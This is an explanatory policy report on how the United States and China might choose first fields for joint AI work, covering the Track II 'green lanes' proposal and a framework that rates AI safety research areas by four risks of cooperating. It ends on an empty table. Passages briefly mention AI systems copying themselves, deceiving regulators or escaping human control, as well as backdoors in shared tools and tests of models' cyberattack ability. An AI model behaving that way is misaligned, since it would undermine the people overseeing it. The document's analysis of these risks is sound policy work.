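# How rival states choose the first fields for joint scientific and technical work on AI

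## What has to be chosen, and why states begin with a small field

Rival states are states that compete for military or technological advantage and treat each other's gains as possible losses. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in this sense during the Cold War, and the United States and China are rivals now. Rivals do work together on science and technology, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, collect the reasons. Some dangers cross borders, which is why American and Chinese officials have agreed to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Some arrangements make a rival easier to predict: the Open Skies Treaty let its members, once including both the United States and Russia, fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Other projects cost more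 than one country wants to pay, as with the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor. (ITER is nine years behind schedule, so sharing the bill has not made it quick.)

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer candidate for such work. Two governments that want to cooperate on it cannot start in every field at once, so they need to choose an initial domain, the field of their first joint work, before they have agreed on anything wider. Within that domain they may run a pilot project, a small piece of work with named participants, a fixed term and a result that both sides can check. If the domain is public health, for example, the pilot project could be a shared model that forecasts how an infectious disease will spread across borders.

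A small field limits what each side exposes. Officials can list in advance the people, data and machines that the other side will see, and they can stop the work without much loss if it goes badly. They can also defend joint work on disease forecasting to a suspicious legislature more easily than an open-ended promise to "cooperate on AI". Officials cannot choose a field from the usual safeguards alone. Bucknall and colleagues write that universities ask their researchers to look into a foreign partner's military links and to consult sanctions and export-control lists, but that few of these tools address the specific features of a given technology.

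### Forms of cooperation and channels for talks

How much a field exposes depends on what the two sides do in it. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that agree on goals and pursue them separately, "collaboration" for parties that do the work jointly, and "cooperation" for both. Scholars do not use these words consistently, but the distinction is useful. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated when they signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, which affirmed a shared intention to steer AI toward good uses but set up no joint work. The American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models, collaborated when they ran a joint testing exercise.

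Rival states can coordinate on subjects that are too sensitive for collaboration. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few subjects are more sensitive, but the agreement did not require either government to show the other anything. A joint test of a medical AI model could require more of them, because one country's engineers might have to handle the other's software or patient data.

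Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, like the US–Chinese meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track II talks are between private experts only, and Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts. The longest-running Track II channel on AI between the two countries links the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with Tsinghua University in Beijing. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li, reports twelve rounds since October 2019, paid for by private foundations. The channel's most tangible product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. But Li points out that the channel has no means of getting those definitions into the work of the US agency that writes technical standards.

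### Researchers and firms are far ahead of governments

Most joint AI work between the two countries has happened without a government agreement about AI. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Bucknall and colleagues give ordinary reasons for such ties. A researcher wants a colleague with a particular skill, and a company wants engineers, suppliers or access to a market.

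Academic papers give the best measure of the scale of collaboration. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports more than 46,000 AI papers with both American and Chinese authors over the preceding decade, more than for any other pair of countries. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), a study of publication records up to 2024, reports that the pair accounts for about 12.4 percent of international collaboration in AI. Daniel Hook of the research technology company Digital Science, also using data up to 2024, found that China was the leading AI research partner of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union (Ellis, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, 2025).

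These are large totals on a falling trend. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who analysed 1.4 million publications, place the peak of international AI collaboration in 2017–2021 and call the years from 2022 to 2025 a "strategic bifurcation". The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, tracks 74 critical technologies, and its figures appear in The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. In 2016 American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in these fields; the share is now slightly more than a quarter. Raw counts can hide such a fall, because the yearly number of papers grew fivefold between 2005 and 2024. ASPI's analysts therefore calculate an intensity,

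I = C / √(R₁ × R₂),

where C is the weighted volume of joint papers and R₁ and R₂ are the two countries' total outputs. By that measure US–Chinese collaboration is drifting back toward its level of 2005.

The United States and China publish so much that they would share many papers even if their authors paired off at random. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) accounts for this by mapping only statistically significant links. For 2017–2021, that map connects the United States to 46 countries and China to 17, mostly neighbours and allies. The 46,000 papers are real joint work, but they are weaker evidence of a special closeness between the two countries than they seem.

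AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, is a much smaller field. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, puts it at about 2 percent of AI research in data to 2023, under a deliberately broad definition. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers and remained so through 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers have no foreign author. Still, the United States and China have plenty of safety work they could connect. For 2019–2024, ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese one, and the Chinese number is growing much faster. In the neighbouring field of AI bias, the US–Chinese pair ranks only fourth. *Whose fairness?* (2026) lists 13 joint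 papers for the pair, compared with 29 for the United States and the United Kingdom, 17 for the United States and Canada, and 14 for the United States and Germany.

AI did not reach the agenda of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents until 2023. Fudan University's *China-U.S. AI Dialogue Takes Another Step Forward* (2026) records that the presidents discussed AI at the White House in September 2026. By that November, the two governments had upgraded their talks to a formal bilateral mechanism, according to Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*.

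### Starting where little is sensitive

A field's sensitivity is the harm to national security that a state expects if its rival gains knowledge, data or access in that field. The low-sensitivity-first approach begins in fields that have little bearing on national security, such as health or climate. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, urges the two governments to explore cooperation as far as they can in less sensitive areas, and proposes pilots in areas including disaster management, smart agriculture and early warning of disease.

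Functionalism, the theory behind this approach, predates AI. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, argued in *A Working Peace System* (1943) that states should begin with practical services that all of them need, run by technical agencies, and leave larger questions of sovereignty alone. In this theory, people who solve concrete problems together get into the habit of cooperating. As more of daily life comes to depend on the shared services, a break would do everyone more harm.

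Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, gave the idea a more exact mechanism in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), which he called spillover. The book studies the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries placed their coal and steel industries under common rules. A common market in coal works badly while each country sets its own railway freight rates, so the companies and officials who benefit from the market press for common rules on transport. Haas thought cooperation would spread only if somebody had an interest in the next step and some institution could take it, and that goodwill alone would not be enough.

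In AI, states might start with a joint flood forecast, move on to a common data format and then to agreed tests of the forecasting model, and eventually make a general practice of testing models together. It is uncertain whether rivals would get that far, because Haas's six countries all belonged to the Western camp, and five were already military allies when the community began.

Research ties offer a rough test of the functionalist approach. Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* compares the topics of joint papers over ten years. Joint work on genetic associations and epidemiology rose by about 78 percent and on geophysics and gravity measurements by about 43 percent, while joint work on advanced neural network applications fell by about 54 percent. The harmless fields survived a bad decade, as the approach predicts, but cooperation did not spread from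 them to the sensitive ones. Functionalists could fairly reply that scattered academics are not a common agency, and that the US Justice Department's China Initiative, launched in 2018 against economic espionage, was frightening researchers away over much of the same period.

### Starting where both sides are in danger

The shared-danger-first approach begins with risks that threaten both sides, even where the subject is sensitive. Its supporters argue that leaders take a political risk at home when they deal with a rival, and that a slightly better crop forecast does not justify that risk, but reducing a danger that neither country can remove alone might. An essay from CISS, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that some AI risks are too large for any country to handle by itself. Sun's list of common risks includes loss of control over advanced systems, biological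 threats and the use of AI by terrorists, and Sun hopes that attention to them will turn competitors into "co-risk bearers". Sun argues for both less sensitive fields and shared risks in the same essay, which suggests that a government can combine the two approaches.

Li's comparison with climate policy gives this side some support. US–Chinese work on climate, a seemingly safe subject, shrank sharply in Donald Trump's first term after leaders withdrew their backing, while research cooperation on AI governance grew during his second. Li attributes that growth to shared risks, the lack of an established international body to assess them, and personal ties among researchers. Private funding may explain as much, since foundations paid for the AI dialogues and no president could end them by losing interest.

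Leaders also act on a danger only if they believe in it. In 2025 the US government removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, and a White House official rejected global governance of AI before the UN Security Council. The knowledge needed to measure a danger may itself be secret. Bucknall and colleagues address this difficulty by rating research areas on four risks of cooperating.

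### Why a state may refuse a deal that benefits it

Both approaches assume that governments will accept work that leaves them better off. Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, disputed this in "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988). A state with no higher authority to protect it has to ask what a partner might later do with its winnings, so it cares about relative gains: whether the rival profits more. Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as

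U = V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own gain, W is the partner's gain, and k is a number above zero that expresses how much the gap worries the state.

Suppose a joint project brings country A a gain of 4 and country B a gain of 7. If k, the weight A gives to the gap between their gains, is 0.5, A values the project at 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 and accepts. If k is 2, A values it at 4 − 2 × 3 = −2 and refuses, giving up a gain of 4. If B also has a k of 2, it values the project at 7 + 2 × 3 = 13, and its eagerness is unlikely to reassure A's officials.

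Grieco expected k to be higher between adversaries than between allies, and higher in security matters than in economic ones. The low-sensitivity-first approach is in effect an attempt to find a field with a small k, while the shared-danger-first approach is an attempt to increase both countries' gains. If the same project also averts a disaster in which each country would lose 10, the gains become 14 and 17. The gap is still 3, so even with k at 2, country A now values the project at 8. But this depends on both countries being about equally exposed, and an unevenly shared danger can make agreement harder than no danger at all. If A would lose only 2 in the disaster and B the full 10, the gains are 6 and 17, and A's valuation drops to −16.

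Negotiators can also shrink the gap, for instance by having B pay more of the costs. Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, showed in 1991 that the worry matters much less when many states take part. This helps little in AI, where two countries lead. Bucknall and colleagues write that the country that leads, or believes it does, may refuse joint work for fear that its rival could use the results, or the access that comes with the work, to catch up.

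### Dual use, and fields that change

Much of the difficulty in setting k for an AI project comes from dual use, meaning that a technology has both civilian and military uses. A program that finds tumours in a scan can share most of its design with one that finds vehicles in a satellite image. Officials can therefore tell little about a field's sensitivity from its name, and have to look at what the partners would exchange. A partner learns less from a finished forecast than from the code that produced it, and may learn less from the code than from the people who wrote it.

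The assessment also goes out of date. New Zealand, which has kept fairly friendly relations with China, renewed its science agreement with Beijing in 2023 but dropped nanotechnology and superconductors from the list of priority fields, The Strategist reports. Health, food and environmental science remained. In the United Kingdom, the national research funding agency's spending on joint projects with China fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022. AI has also become more of a security concern. Bucknall and colleagues compare the AI research of the early 2000s to nuclear research before governments treated it as a security matter, and warn that safeguards that seemed sufficient then may not be later.

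Joint work on health could follow. The Quincy Institute paper describes the biological topics in which joint work grew as generally remote from national security, but it also lists biotechnology, along with AI and semiconductors, as a field where civilian and military uses may overlap.

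## The "green lanes" proposal: healthcare, climate and business software first

A group of American and Chinese experts who met in Suzhou in December 2023 asked the two governments to open "green lanes", fields in which companies from both countries could develop AI together under agreed rules. Health came first on the group's list. The proposal is an unusually concrete plan for starting with less sensitive fields. The group met again in 2024 and 2025 and changed much of the proposal.

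### Who wrote it

The group is the U.S.–China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit organisation in New York, started it in 2019 and has run it with the China-U.S. Green Fund since 2022. Xu Lin, the fund's chairman, leads the Chinese delegation and used to work at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Admiral Dennis Blair leads the American delegation. He commanded US forces in the Pacific and later served as director of national intelligence (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2024), so he was familiar with the kinds of security objections a proposal might face.

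Most of the other delegates come from business, trade associations and universities. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2023) names seven Americans and 13 Chinese, including a venture-capital banker, a private-equity adviser and several people from the semiconductor industry. Nobody on either list held a post in medicine, public health or climate science. That may be why the delegates recommended those fields without describing a project in any of them. (Health specialists have had their own dialogue since 2017, as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Dialogue* records.)

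Each round ends in a non-binding "consensus agreement", which the two host organisations send to agencies in both governments. The latest known agreement is from the eighth round, held in Beijing in October 2025.

### The test for choosing a field

In Suzhou, the delegates looked for fields with "low national security sensitivity and high societal benefit". They named healthcare, food and agriculture, climate change and scientific research. They also added non-critical business software, such as tools for coding, sales targeting, staff hiring, financial services and predictive maintenance (forecasting when a machine will need repair).

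In Grieco's terms, the first condition keeps k small and the second raises both countries' gains. The test doesn't limit the gap between those gains, so a field that passes could still benefit one country far more than the other, which is tolerable only while k stays small.

The delegates gave no scale for either condition and proposed no one to do the rating. They also seem to have applied the second condition loosely. A better sales-targeting program may be worth a lot to the company that buys it, but it is hard to see how it would be of high benefit to society. Business software probably made the list because it looked harmless and companies wanted it.

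### How a green lane would work

Suppose an American company and a Chinese one want to work together to build a model that finds diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Under the Suzhou proposal, government negotiators would first have to put this kind of work on a whitelist. The delegates wanted the whitelist to begin with healthcare, climate change and non-sensitive business applications, and they intended the resulting products for use in both countries.

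Officials would then settle which data may cross the border. The delegates listed size, security and anonymisation as the points to agree on. For the eye model, officials would decide how many photographs may move, how the companies must store them, and what they must remove so that nobody can trace a photograph to a patient. The stated aim was a mechanism for sharing public data, which fits a government weather archive better than a hospital's records.

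The next step would be what the delegates called "AI model review", a check that a model does not pose unacceptable safety, economic or social risks. They did not propose a reviewer or define "unacceptable", and the two governments could easily disagree about what it means. Chinese rules on generative AI, for instance, require output to uphold "core socialist values", which no American reviewer would test for. Such disagreements might affect a chatbot that answers patients' questions, though probably not an eye-disease model.

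The companies leading in generative AI would also agree to a code of conduct, modelled on the voluntary commitments that American firms had made to the White House. Finally, officials would monitor the work in the lanes, adjust their policies, and look for new fields. Spillover would have to happen at this last step. Companies already earning money in one lane would have the interest in a next step that Haas thought necessary, but the institution is missing because the delegates left the monitoring to "both countries" without creating a body to do it.

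The two governments usually control technology by publishing what they forbid, but under a whitelist they would publish what they permit. A company inside a green lane would know that its work was permitted and would not have to guess how officials might read an export rule. Unlisted fields would get no such protection. But in the Suzhou text's chapter on data, the delegates recommended nearly the opposite default, that data should flow freely unless a government has designated it sensitive or restricted. They did not reconcile the two rules, and a company with data from an unlisted field would need to know which applies.

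Although the plan was to begin where little is sensitive, one of the delegates' steps for setting up green lanes asked both countries to avoid restricting exports of AI chips on national-security grounds. The United States had tightened these restrictions two months before. In a passage attributed only to them, the Chinese delegates added that the most fruitful cooperation on AI would also need agreements on chip exports and access to large data sets. Functionalists expect success in the easy fields to make hard questions easier to resolve, but the Chinese delegates were saying that governments had to deal with the hard questions before cooperation in the easy fields could achieve the most.

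As their own condition, the Americans wanted China to commit to ending exit bans and detentions of foreign businesspeople, especially those doing market research with openly available data. Analysts who are afraid to travel to China would benefit little from a green lane for data.

### How the list changed

The terms "green lanes" and "whitelists" had disappeared from the agreement by the next meeting, in Washington, and they did not return in 2025. The table compares the three agreements with a later Chinese proposal.

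| Text | First fields | Joint work proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Suzhou, December 2023 | Healthcare, climate change, non-sensitive business applications | Companies build products for both markets in green lanes |
| Washington, October 2024 | Climate change, healthcare | Researchers exchange data and models for climate prediction, weather monitoring and disease treatment |
| Beijing, October 2025 | Healthcare, biotechnology, green technology | Researchers develop AI models together |
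| Yicai Global, November 2026 | Extreme weather, energy storage materials, clean energy, basic mathematics, astronomy | Researchers run joint projects that exclude military uses and attacks on infrastructure |

Business software and the idea of companies building products for both markets dropped out after 2023. A plausible reason is that joint research requires less of a government. Officials can let two universities work on a model without deciding whether either country's hospitals may buy it.

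Exchanging data had also become harder. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2024) notes that an American executive order that year prohibited the transfer of sensitive personal data, including genomic and health information, to countries such as China. The dialogue's delegates still recommended exchanging data for disease treatment.

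The Beijing agreement differs most from the Suzhou one on testing. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), both sides thought interoperable evaluation methods were a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how safely it behaves, and two evaluations are interoperable if each side can read and use the other's results. Suppose a model misses 6 percent of tumours, and American rules allow 5 percent while Chinese rules allow 8. The two governments would have to agree on a single limit to set a uniform standard, but interoperable methods would only require them to agree on how to measure the miss rate. The Americans could then reject the model and the Chinese could approve it.

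Even this work depends on shared terms. In 2023 the delegates asked linguists and specialists to compile a glossary of AI terms, much like the one the Brookings–Tsinghua channel produced. Two years later they were still explaining that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security" and does not match what Americans mean by "AI security", which is mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber operations and loss of control.

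The 2025 delegates also moved some way toward the shared-danger-first approach. They recommended a high-level dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on scenarios for losing control of an AI system, and a norm against cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres. Their two pilot ideas, both from the semiconductor chapter, are not obviously low in sensitivity either. One would put Chinese firms' robots into American factories, and the other would use Chinese batteries to store electricity for the American grid and AI data centres. An American official who worries about Chinese equipment in critical infrastructure would probably object to the batteries before anything on the Suzhou list.

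### Red lines and a cooperation list

Zhang Yue's November 2026 article for Yicai Global proposes a tiered framework of "competitive red lines and a cooperation list", in which the governments would instead start by naming the fields that stay closed. Military AI, capabilities for attacking critical infrastructure and advanced chip design would remain under strict restrictions. The cooperation list would cover AI safety, basic science, technical standards, intellectual property, green computing and global development.

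Naming the closed fields has a practical advantage. The Suzhou delegates asked for green lanes and relief from chip controls in the same recommendation, so an American official could not easily accept the lanes without appearing to concede on the controls. Zhang takes the chip controls as given, so an official could accept the list without giving anything up. But Zhang expects competition in frontier models to continue, and many commercial uses of AI appear on neither list, so companies working in these areas would be no better informed than before.

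Zhang's research fields, which do not include healthcare, are better chosen than the Suzhou ones in one respect. Work on extreme weather, materials, mathematics or astronomy uses data about nature, so it largely avoids patients' records, and researchers can publish the results without agreeing on who may sell a product. The fields still have some bearing on security, because number theory underlies much of the encryption that protects banks and armies, and a general advance in mathematics could matter to both countries' intelligence agencies. There is also industrial rivalry over storage materials. The Track II delegates reported in 2024 that Beijing had begun to require licences for exports of graphite and lithium compounds, which battery makers need.

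Zhang is more ambitious about testing than the Beijing delegates were. Zhang calls for mutual recognition of technical standards in watermarking, labelling of AI-generated content, privacy protection and safety testing. In the tumour example, approval in China would then count as approval in the United States, even though the American limit is stricter. Zhang argues that companies pay twice when each market requires a separate evaluation. This is a good argument for mutual recognition of labels on AI-generated pictures, where a mistake does little harm. But mutual recognition of safety tests would require each government to trust the other's inspectors, and rivals have the least reason to do that.

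### Problems with the test

The best-known objection to the Suzhou delegates' test is that COVID-19 showed these fields can become politically sensitive. The delegates conceded this in a parenthesis but said the two countries should cooperate anyway. During the pandemic, governments disputed the origin of the virus, and work that had looked like ordinary public health came under suspicion. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had received American grant money to study bat coronaviruses. In September 2023, three months before the Suzhou meeting, the US health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years.

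In Grieco's formula, a crisis of this kind raises k but leaves the gains unchanged. Suppose a disease-forecasting project gains country A 6 and country B 8. With k at 0.5, A values the project at 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5. If an epidemic and an angry legislature push k to 4, A values it at 6 − 4 × 2 = −2 and pulls out, just when the forecasts would be most useful. Rating a field only once, in a calm year, will not reveal this risk.

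Health could still be a first field despite this objection. The Quincy Institute found growth in joint epidemiology papers, which suggests that researchers can keep working together during political conflict. But those researchers did not need a government to list their subject. Opening a green lane is an official act, and the minister who does it can be held accountable.

Biotechnology shows how much a field's sensitivity rating depends on who assigns it. The Beijing delegates classed it as not sensitive for national security, in the same agreement that names biological risks as a central concern of American AI security. A year later, the US Treasury proposed extending its restrictions on American investment in China to biotechnology (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). Software coding, which probably seemed the least sensitive item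 on the Suzhou list, raises a similar difficulty. A model that is good at writing programs can also be good at finding flaws that attackers could exploit, and Zhang would keep offensive capabilities of that kind behind a red line.

The test also measures only harm to states. The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Makers of such software must control risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight, because a biased program can keep people from getting a job or a loan. These harms don't endanger a country, so both uses can easily pass a test of national-security sensitivity. A predictive-maintenance program for office lifts would also pass, and should, but one for a power grid is more sensitive because it holds information on where the grid is weak.

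The delegates knew about the Act, on which EU negotiators had reached agreement that same week. They contrasted its "top down and comprehensive" approach with the lighter one they recommended for the United States and China. Their model review would cover social risks, so a discriminatory hiring tool could enter a green lane and still be rejected before anyone used it. But applicants and borrowers would then depend entirely on the review for protection, and the delegates described that step least. It would have been safer to add harm to individuals as a third condition of the test and to leave hiring and lending out of the first lanes.

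### What the governments have done

Neither government is known to have replied publicly to the green-lanes proposal, and the later agreements suggest officials did not take it up. The delegates had meant the whitelist for the official AI talks that Presidents Biden and Xi had just promised. By October 2024, however, they were describing those talks as discussions of national security issues and asking officials to widen them. In October 2025 they were still urging the governments to start or revive official talks on AI in healthcare, biotechnology and green energy, and they called existing official contacts "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained".

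Health still has semi-official support. In August 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosted a separate Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) reports that participants called for exchanges in areas including healthcare, AI and food security. Among the roughly 40 participants, Xinhua mentions Chinese government personnel but only business and strategic affairs figures from the American side.

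The two governments have adopted something similar to a green lane for trade in goods. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a Board of Trade in May 2026 to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods". By November the two sides had agreed to identify $30 billion of such goods in each direction for more favourable tariffs, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). A companion Board of Investment is to help decide in which "nonstrategic, nonsensitive" areas Chinese investors could avoid American security screening. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects that plan to be controversial in the United States, which suggests that a field can remain politically disputed even after it is labelled non-sensitive. Neither government has presented the boards as an answer to the Track II proposal,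 and goods such as soybeans are much easier to classify than software.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the tariff plan in a speech to the National Committee, the American host of the Track II dialogue. He also said the new official talks on AI would cover testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgement in command, and a direct channel for the governments to warn each other of serious incidents. The reported agenda did not include healthcare, climate or business software.

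## A framework that rates AI safety research by four risks of cooperating

While the delegates in Suzhou rated whole fields, such as healthcare or climate, Bucknall and colleagues rate parts of one field, technical research on AI safety, by what could go wrong if rivals worked on them together. AI safety is a typical choice for the shared-danger-first approach, since an AI system that escapes human control could hurt both countries. But within that field, Bucknall and colleagues look for the work that would give the least away, which is the test used in the low-sensitivity-first approach.

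### The four risks

The first risk is that joint safety research advances dangerous capabilities everywhere. In a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This makes harmful answers rarer, but it also makes the model more useful for almost any purpose. Two rivals who improved the technique together might strengthen AI systems around the world, including some that neither wants strengthened. Bucknall and colleagues add that a country may have reason to avoid such research even when working alone.

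The second risk is that the work advances the rival's capabilities more than one's own, which is the relative-gains worry applied to AI. It can occur without the first. If the leading country explains a method its engineers have used for years, the rival catches up a little, but the world's best models are no better than before. Capabilities can also advance everywhere without either country gaining on the other, for example when two equally advanced countries find a better way to train models to write code.

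The third risk is exposing sensitive information about technology other than AI. Researchers estimating the damage AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure need to know in detail how that infrastructure works, and few governments would share that information with a rival. The fourth risk is giving a partner opportunities to do harm. A partner could put a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in software that both sides will use, or could use computers meant for safety experiments for something else.

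Bucknall and colleagues rate four research areas against each risk. In each area, governments or experts have already begun or proposed cooperation.

| Area | Advances dangerous capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
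| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

No area scores worse than "moderate" on any of the four risks, partly because each rating covers many possible projects, some of which would score much worse than the area as a whole.

### Verification mechanisms

A verification mechanism is a technical way to check whether a claim about an AI system, its data or its computing power is true. If a developer said it had trained a model on a particular set of data, a verification method would confirm or refute that claim without revealing what else the model had learned from. Both sides therefore know in advance what the check can reveal, which is why the area scores "minimal" on both risks that concern capabilities. The Open Skies Treaty applied the same principle by allowing observation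 aircraft to carry only certified sensors with a resolution fixed beforehand.

Exposure is harder to rule out. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre will also see its security systems. Engineers who want to build a check into a chip may need to know how the chip works, though some proposed devices would work with any chip. A partner could also hide a flaw in a jointly built tool so that it reports compliance when there is none. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders who find flaws in it. But a government is more likely to trust a tool that its own engineers helped to build.

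Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, is an exception to these ratings. Researchers trying to prove something about a system may discover properties that its developers did not know about, and some of those could make it more capable. This is mostly a future concern, because the methods cannot yet handle language models or complex autonomous agents.

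Verification has some support from scientists on both sides. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are Track II meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and their 2024 Venice round highlighted verification as an area for cooperation. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier statements from the dialogues. The Ditchley statement called for coordinated global action on AI risks, and the Beijing statement set "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves autonomously and deceiving regulators. Red lines are of little use unless somebody can tell when a system has crossed one, so verification was a natural next topic. But the Safe AI Forum, which convenes the dialogues, employs two of Bucknall's co-authors, so the Venice round is not independent evidence for their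 paper's ratings.

### Shared protocols

Protocols are written procedures for developing and using AI well, such as the steps a company should take before it releases a model. They score "minimal" on all four risks, because the partners write down what both already know and neither gets access to the other's systems. The partners can leave out any topic that would require sharing secrets. They can also agree on an outcome, such as requiring outsiders to test a model before its release, and let each country decide how to achieve it.

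Both countries have material to work from. Several Western developers have published safety frameworks, which state the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find one. In China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has published safety commitments signed by 17 companies. Both governments were also among the 30 that worked on the May 2024 interim international report on AI safety, a review of the science.

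Standards for protecting a model's weights are a riskier kind of protocol. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Both countries want to prevent theft, but each suspects the other of attempting it. A detailed account of how a laboratory guards its weights would help a thief. Bucknall and colleagues would therefore limit cooperation to general frameworks, much as countries agree on international standards for cryptography but keep their own implementations secret.

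### Infrastructure

Infrastructure here means the systems outside an AI model that researchers need for safety work, from computing clusters to software packages. It scores worse because it has so many uses. A cluster that two governments buy for safety experiments could also train a military model, and a joint project that builds on existing national facilities may require each side to describe them to the other.

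Bucknall and colleagues think sharing machines could reduce one risk, because each country would have a better chance of noticing if the other were making rapid progress toward a strategic capability. This argument holds only if each side can see what the other is running, and a government with something to hide would probably run it on other machines.

Software for testing models is much safer to cooperate on than the rest of the area. The British AI safety institute's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot are general frameworks for running evaluations, and researchers from several countries used both in a pilot testing exercise in 2024. One country built each framework on its own, and others then used it. This suggests that rivals could share infrastructure cautiously if one side publishes its code and the other inspects it before using it. An international research cluster would pool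 money as the particle physics laboratory CERN does, but it would be at the other extreme of safety because it would carry every risk that the paper attributes to shared computers.

### Evaluations

Evaluations do not directly improve a model, but a tester looking for a dangerous ability has to bring out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. A partner who learns the tester's elicitation methods may also learn how to get more out of its own models. For example, early language models did much better on many tasks when users told them to "think step by step", and developers later built that instruction into some of their products. A demanding test of a dangerous skill also gives a developer who wants that skill a target.

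The rating for exposure is "moderate" because writing a good test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons requires knowing a good deal about those weapons. Openings for harm depend on the form of the work. Two teams can write test questions together with little danger, but running a test together may give a partner access to the model.

Research on the science of evaluation carries less risk. For example, researchers can study how scores become too high when a model has seen the test questions during training, and they need no secret information to do so. In Beijing in 2025, the Track II delegates picked interoperable evaluation methods as a realistic near-term goal. Bucknall and colleagues put evaluations among the harder areas, but an agreement on how to measure and report a result is close to a protocol. The delegates' goal looks sensible as long as it excludes the best ways to bring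 out dangerous abilities.

### Why verification and protocols come out as easier

In work on verification and protocols, the partners can agree beforehand on what each will learn from the other. Verification involves one side making a claim and the other checking it, while protocols involve both sides writing down what is already common knowledge. Work on infrastructure and evaluations can produce surprises, because a general-purpose computer has uses that no agreement lists, and a good test may reveal an ability that nobody expected.

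The areas differ fairly widely in risk. If "minimal" counts as 0, "minimal/moderate" as 1 and "moderate" as 2, the four ratings add up to 0 for protocols, 2 for verification, 5 for evaluations and 6 for infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues do not add up their ratings, and they are right not to, since one intolerable risk makes a project unacceptable however low the other three are. They also say that states need not avoid evaluations or infrastructure.

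### Two projects compared

Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning can be applied to two projects they do not rate. One is a common format for reporting AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Existing public databases rely on news articles and so miss incidents that the press does not report. Two governments could agree on a form with six entries: the date, the kind of system, what happened, the kind of harm, its severity from 1 to 5, and whether the developer has fixed the fault. Each government would collect and keep its own forms.

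This project scores "minimal" on every risk, since the form describes failures in general terms and neither side gets access to anything. The rating would change if the governments began to exchange completed forms. If one government reported that an AI agent had entered a hospital's network through an unrepaired flaw, the other would learn where to find the flaw. The governments could lower that risk by holding each report until the hospital had repaired the flaw, and by leaving out the hospital's name.

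The other project is a joint test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. American and Chinese engineers build a realistic copy of a power company's network and try to get the best performance they can from an American model. The test would do little to advance AI capabilities worldwide, although developers could try to make their models score well on it if it were hard and realistic. The Chinese engineers would learn American elicitation methods, which could help them more than the Americans, and would have access to the model and the machines that run it. The most serious risk comes from the copy of the network, because any copy realistic enough for a good test would show how the real network is built and defended. That risk calls for a rating of "high", which Bucknall and colleagues never had to use.

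| Risk | Incident format | Joint cyberattack test | Redesigned test |
|---|---|---|---|
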